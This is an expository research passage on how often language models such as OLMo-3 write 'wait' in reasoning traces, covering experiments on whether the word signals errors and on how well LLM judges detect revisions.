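OLMo-3's developers included reasoning traces in mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on more selective data. The word "wait" became about a hundred times as common during this phase. Human experts who didn't know which stage the samples came from judged 2 of 27 uses from before mid-training to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after it. Accuracy rose sharply at the same time, but mid-training also taught the model a great deal of mathematics, so the word's contribution to that rise is unknown.

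Zero-RL then made "wait" even more common. On one problem, the base model used "wait" 10 times, a checkpoint from partway through training used it 16 times, and the final model used it 36 times. All three reached the right answer, and the final model's response was only about 28% longer than the base model's. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates something already correct. Over the training run, sentences containing reflection markers shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common.

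The increase depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own reinforcement learning setup, and after 400 steps it used "wait" 0.81 times as often as at the start, compared with 1.58 times in the developers' run. Sampling temperature has an even larger effect. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the final model's rate to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, but 29% of its answers reached the length limit, so many of those "waits" may come from repetitive loops.

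### A word that reinforcement learning removed

Kou and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on how a model learns to write "wait" and keeps writing it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct traces containing sentences that began with "Wait,". They trained other copies on the same traces with the word deleted or replaced by "Next,".

After fine-tuning, the first student wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, while the student trained on traces without the word wrote it 0.03 times. In this experiment, deleting the word from the traces kept it almost entirely out of the student's answers. The larger deletion experiments did not measure how often their students wrote the word.

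The researchers then applied reinforcement learning for 400 steps. The first student stopped writing "wait", with no occurrences in about 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Two runs that started from the same base model without fine-tuning on traces reached 74.2% and 74.4%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens to test whether "wait" had disappeared only because training favoured shorter answers. Nearly half of the fine-tuned student's answers had hit the original limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. With the higher limit, "wait" again fell, from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01 among finished answers, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. The accuracy of the student trained on "Next," rose from 40.2% to 66.6%.

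The deletion experiments did not test a neutral replacement word, and this last comparison comes close to doing so. "Wait" had an advantage of 3.7 points after fine-tuning and 1.6 points after reinforcement learning, but these figures come from single runs of one small model. An opening word that "Next," can replace may also have had little to do with checking. The experiment shows that a model can lose the word and improve greatly, but not what happens to a "wait" that regularly introduces a useful check.

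### "Wait" as a signal of error

If "wait" reflects real doubt, a model should write it more often after a mistake than after correct work. To test this, Kou and colleagues gave models two copies of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an inserted arithmetic error. For the running example, the copies might end in "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 340 + 58 = 398". The researchers recorded whether a reflection phrase appeared in the next two sentences.

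A phrase after an error is a hit, and a phrase after correct work is a false alarm. A model that writes "wait" everywhere gets many of both, so the hit rate alone says little about whether it can tell errors from correct steps. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses two measures instead:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the phrase better distinguishes errors from correct steps, and d′ is zero if the phrase is equally common after both. A lower c means the model writes the phrase more readily, whether or not the preceding step is wrong.

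Suppose one model has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Its d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and its c is 0.51. A second model with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. The second model is better at telling errors from correct work, but it also interrupts correct work twice as often.

OLMo-3 changed in the same direction during zero-RL. The figures below are for "wait" alone.

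| | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct work | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

When the researchers counted any reflection phrase, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. This contradicted the prediction they made before the experiment, that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

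Even so, a "wait" from the final model is weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error. At the measured rates, the model would write "wait" after about 37 of those 50 steps and after about 241 of the 950 correct ones. Then 13% of its "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% for the base model.

The change did not appear in every model. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that had learned from traces before reinforcement learning, d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and c rose from −0.20 to −0.05.

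If errors affect whether a model writes a word, that choice must depend partly on something the model computes beforehand, which agrees with the experiments on internal states. However, the test covers only inserted arithmetic errors and doesn't record whether the model then corrected them.

### Automated judges of revision

Counting words misses corrections made without a phrase such as "wait", so many researchers ask a language model to decide whether a sentence revises earlier work. Kou and colleagues checked two such models against a panel of ten experts, who labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which checkpoint had written them. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise earlier work.

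| Judge | Base model | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

According to the experts' labels, revision became more common during training. The labels from gpt-oss-20b showed the same trend, but Qwen's showed the opposite. The size of the increase is uncertain because the sample is small, and the 95% interval around the experts' figure of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

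This was hard to predict from Qwen's overall agreement with the experts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for Qwen and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. But Qwen's mistakes were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it labeled revisions that the experts did not. A judge can be reasonably accurate on average and still get a trend wrong if its accuracy changes with the style of the model it is judging.

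The same problem left a direct test of whether "wait" triggers revision inconclusive. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps and had OLMo-3 continue. With Qwen as the judge, the final OLMo-3 model revised the correct step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,", a gap of 15.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the base model. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the final model's gap was only 6.2 points. On 40 continuations that the experts also labelled, Qwen's labels included just 27% of the revisions the experts found. A simple rule that looked for changed values found no effect of "Wait,", but a larger language model confirmed only 5 of the 50 changes the rule flagged.

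Several other studies of reflection, including Gandhi and colleagues', depend on automated labels. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could mistake an ordinary search for reflection, as when an answer tried 496, saw that it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. Essential AI compared its own judge, DeepSeek-V3, with human labels on three datasets. People agreed with at least 95% of the judge's "openly reflective" labels, but the judge missed between 24% and 39% of the answers that people had marked as openly reflective. If it misses fewer such answers as a model's writing becomes clearer, some of the measured growth in reflection during pretraining could come from better detection.
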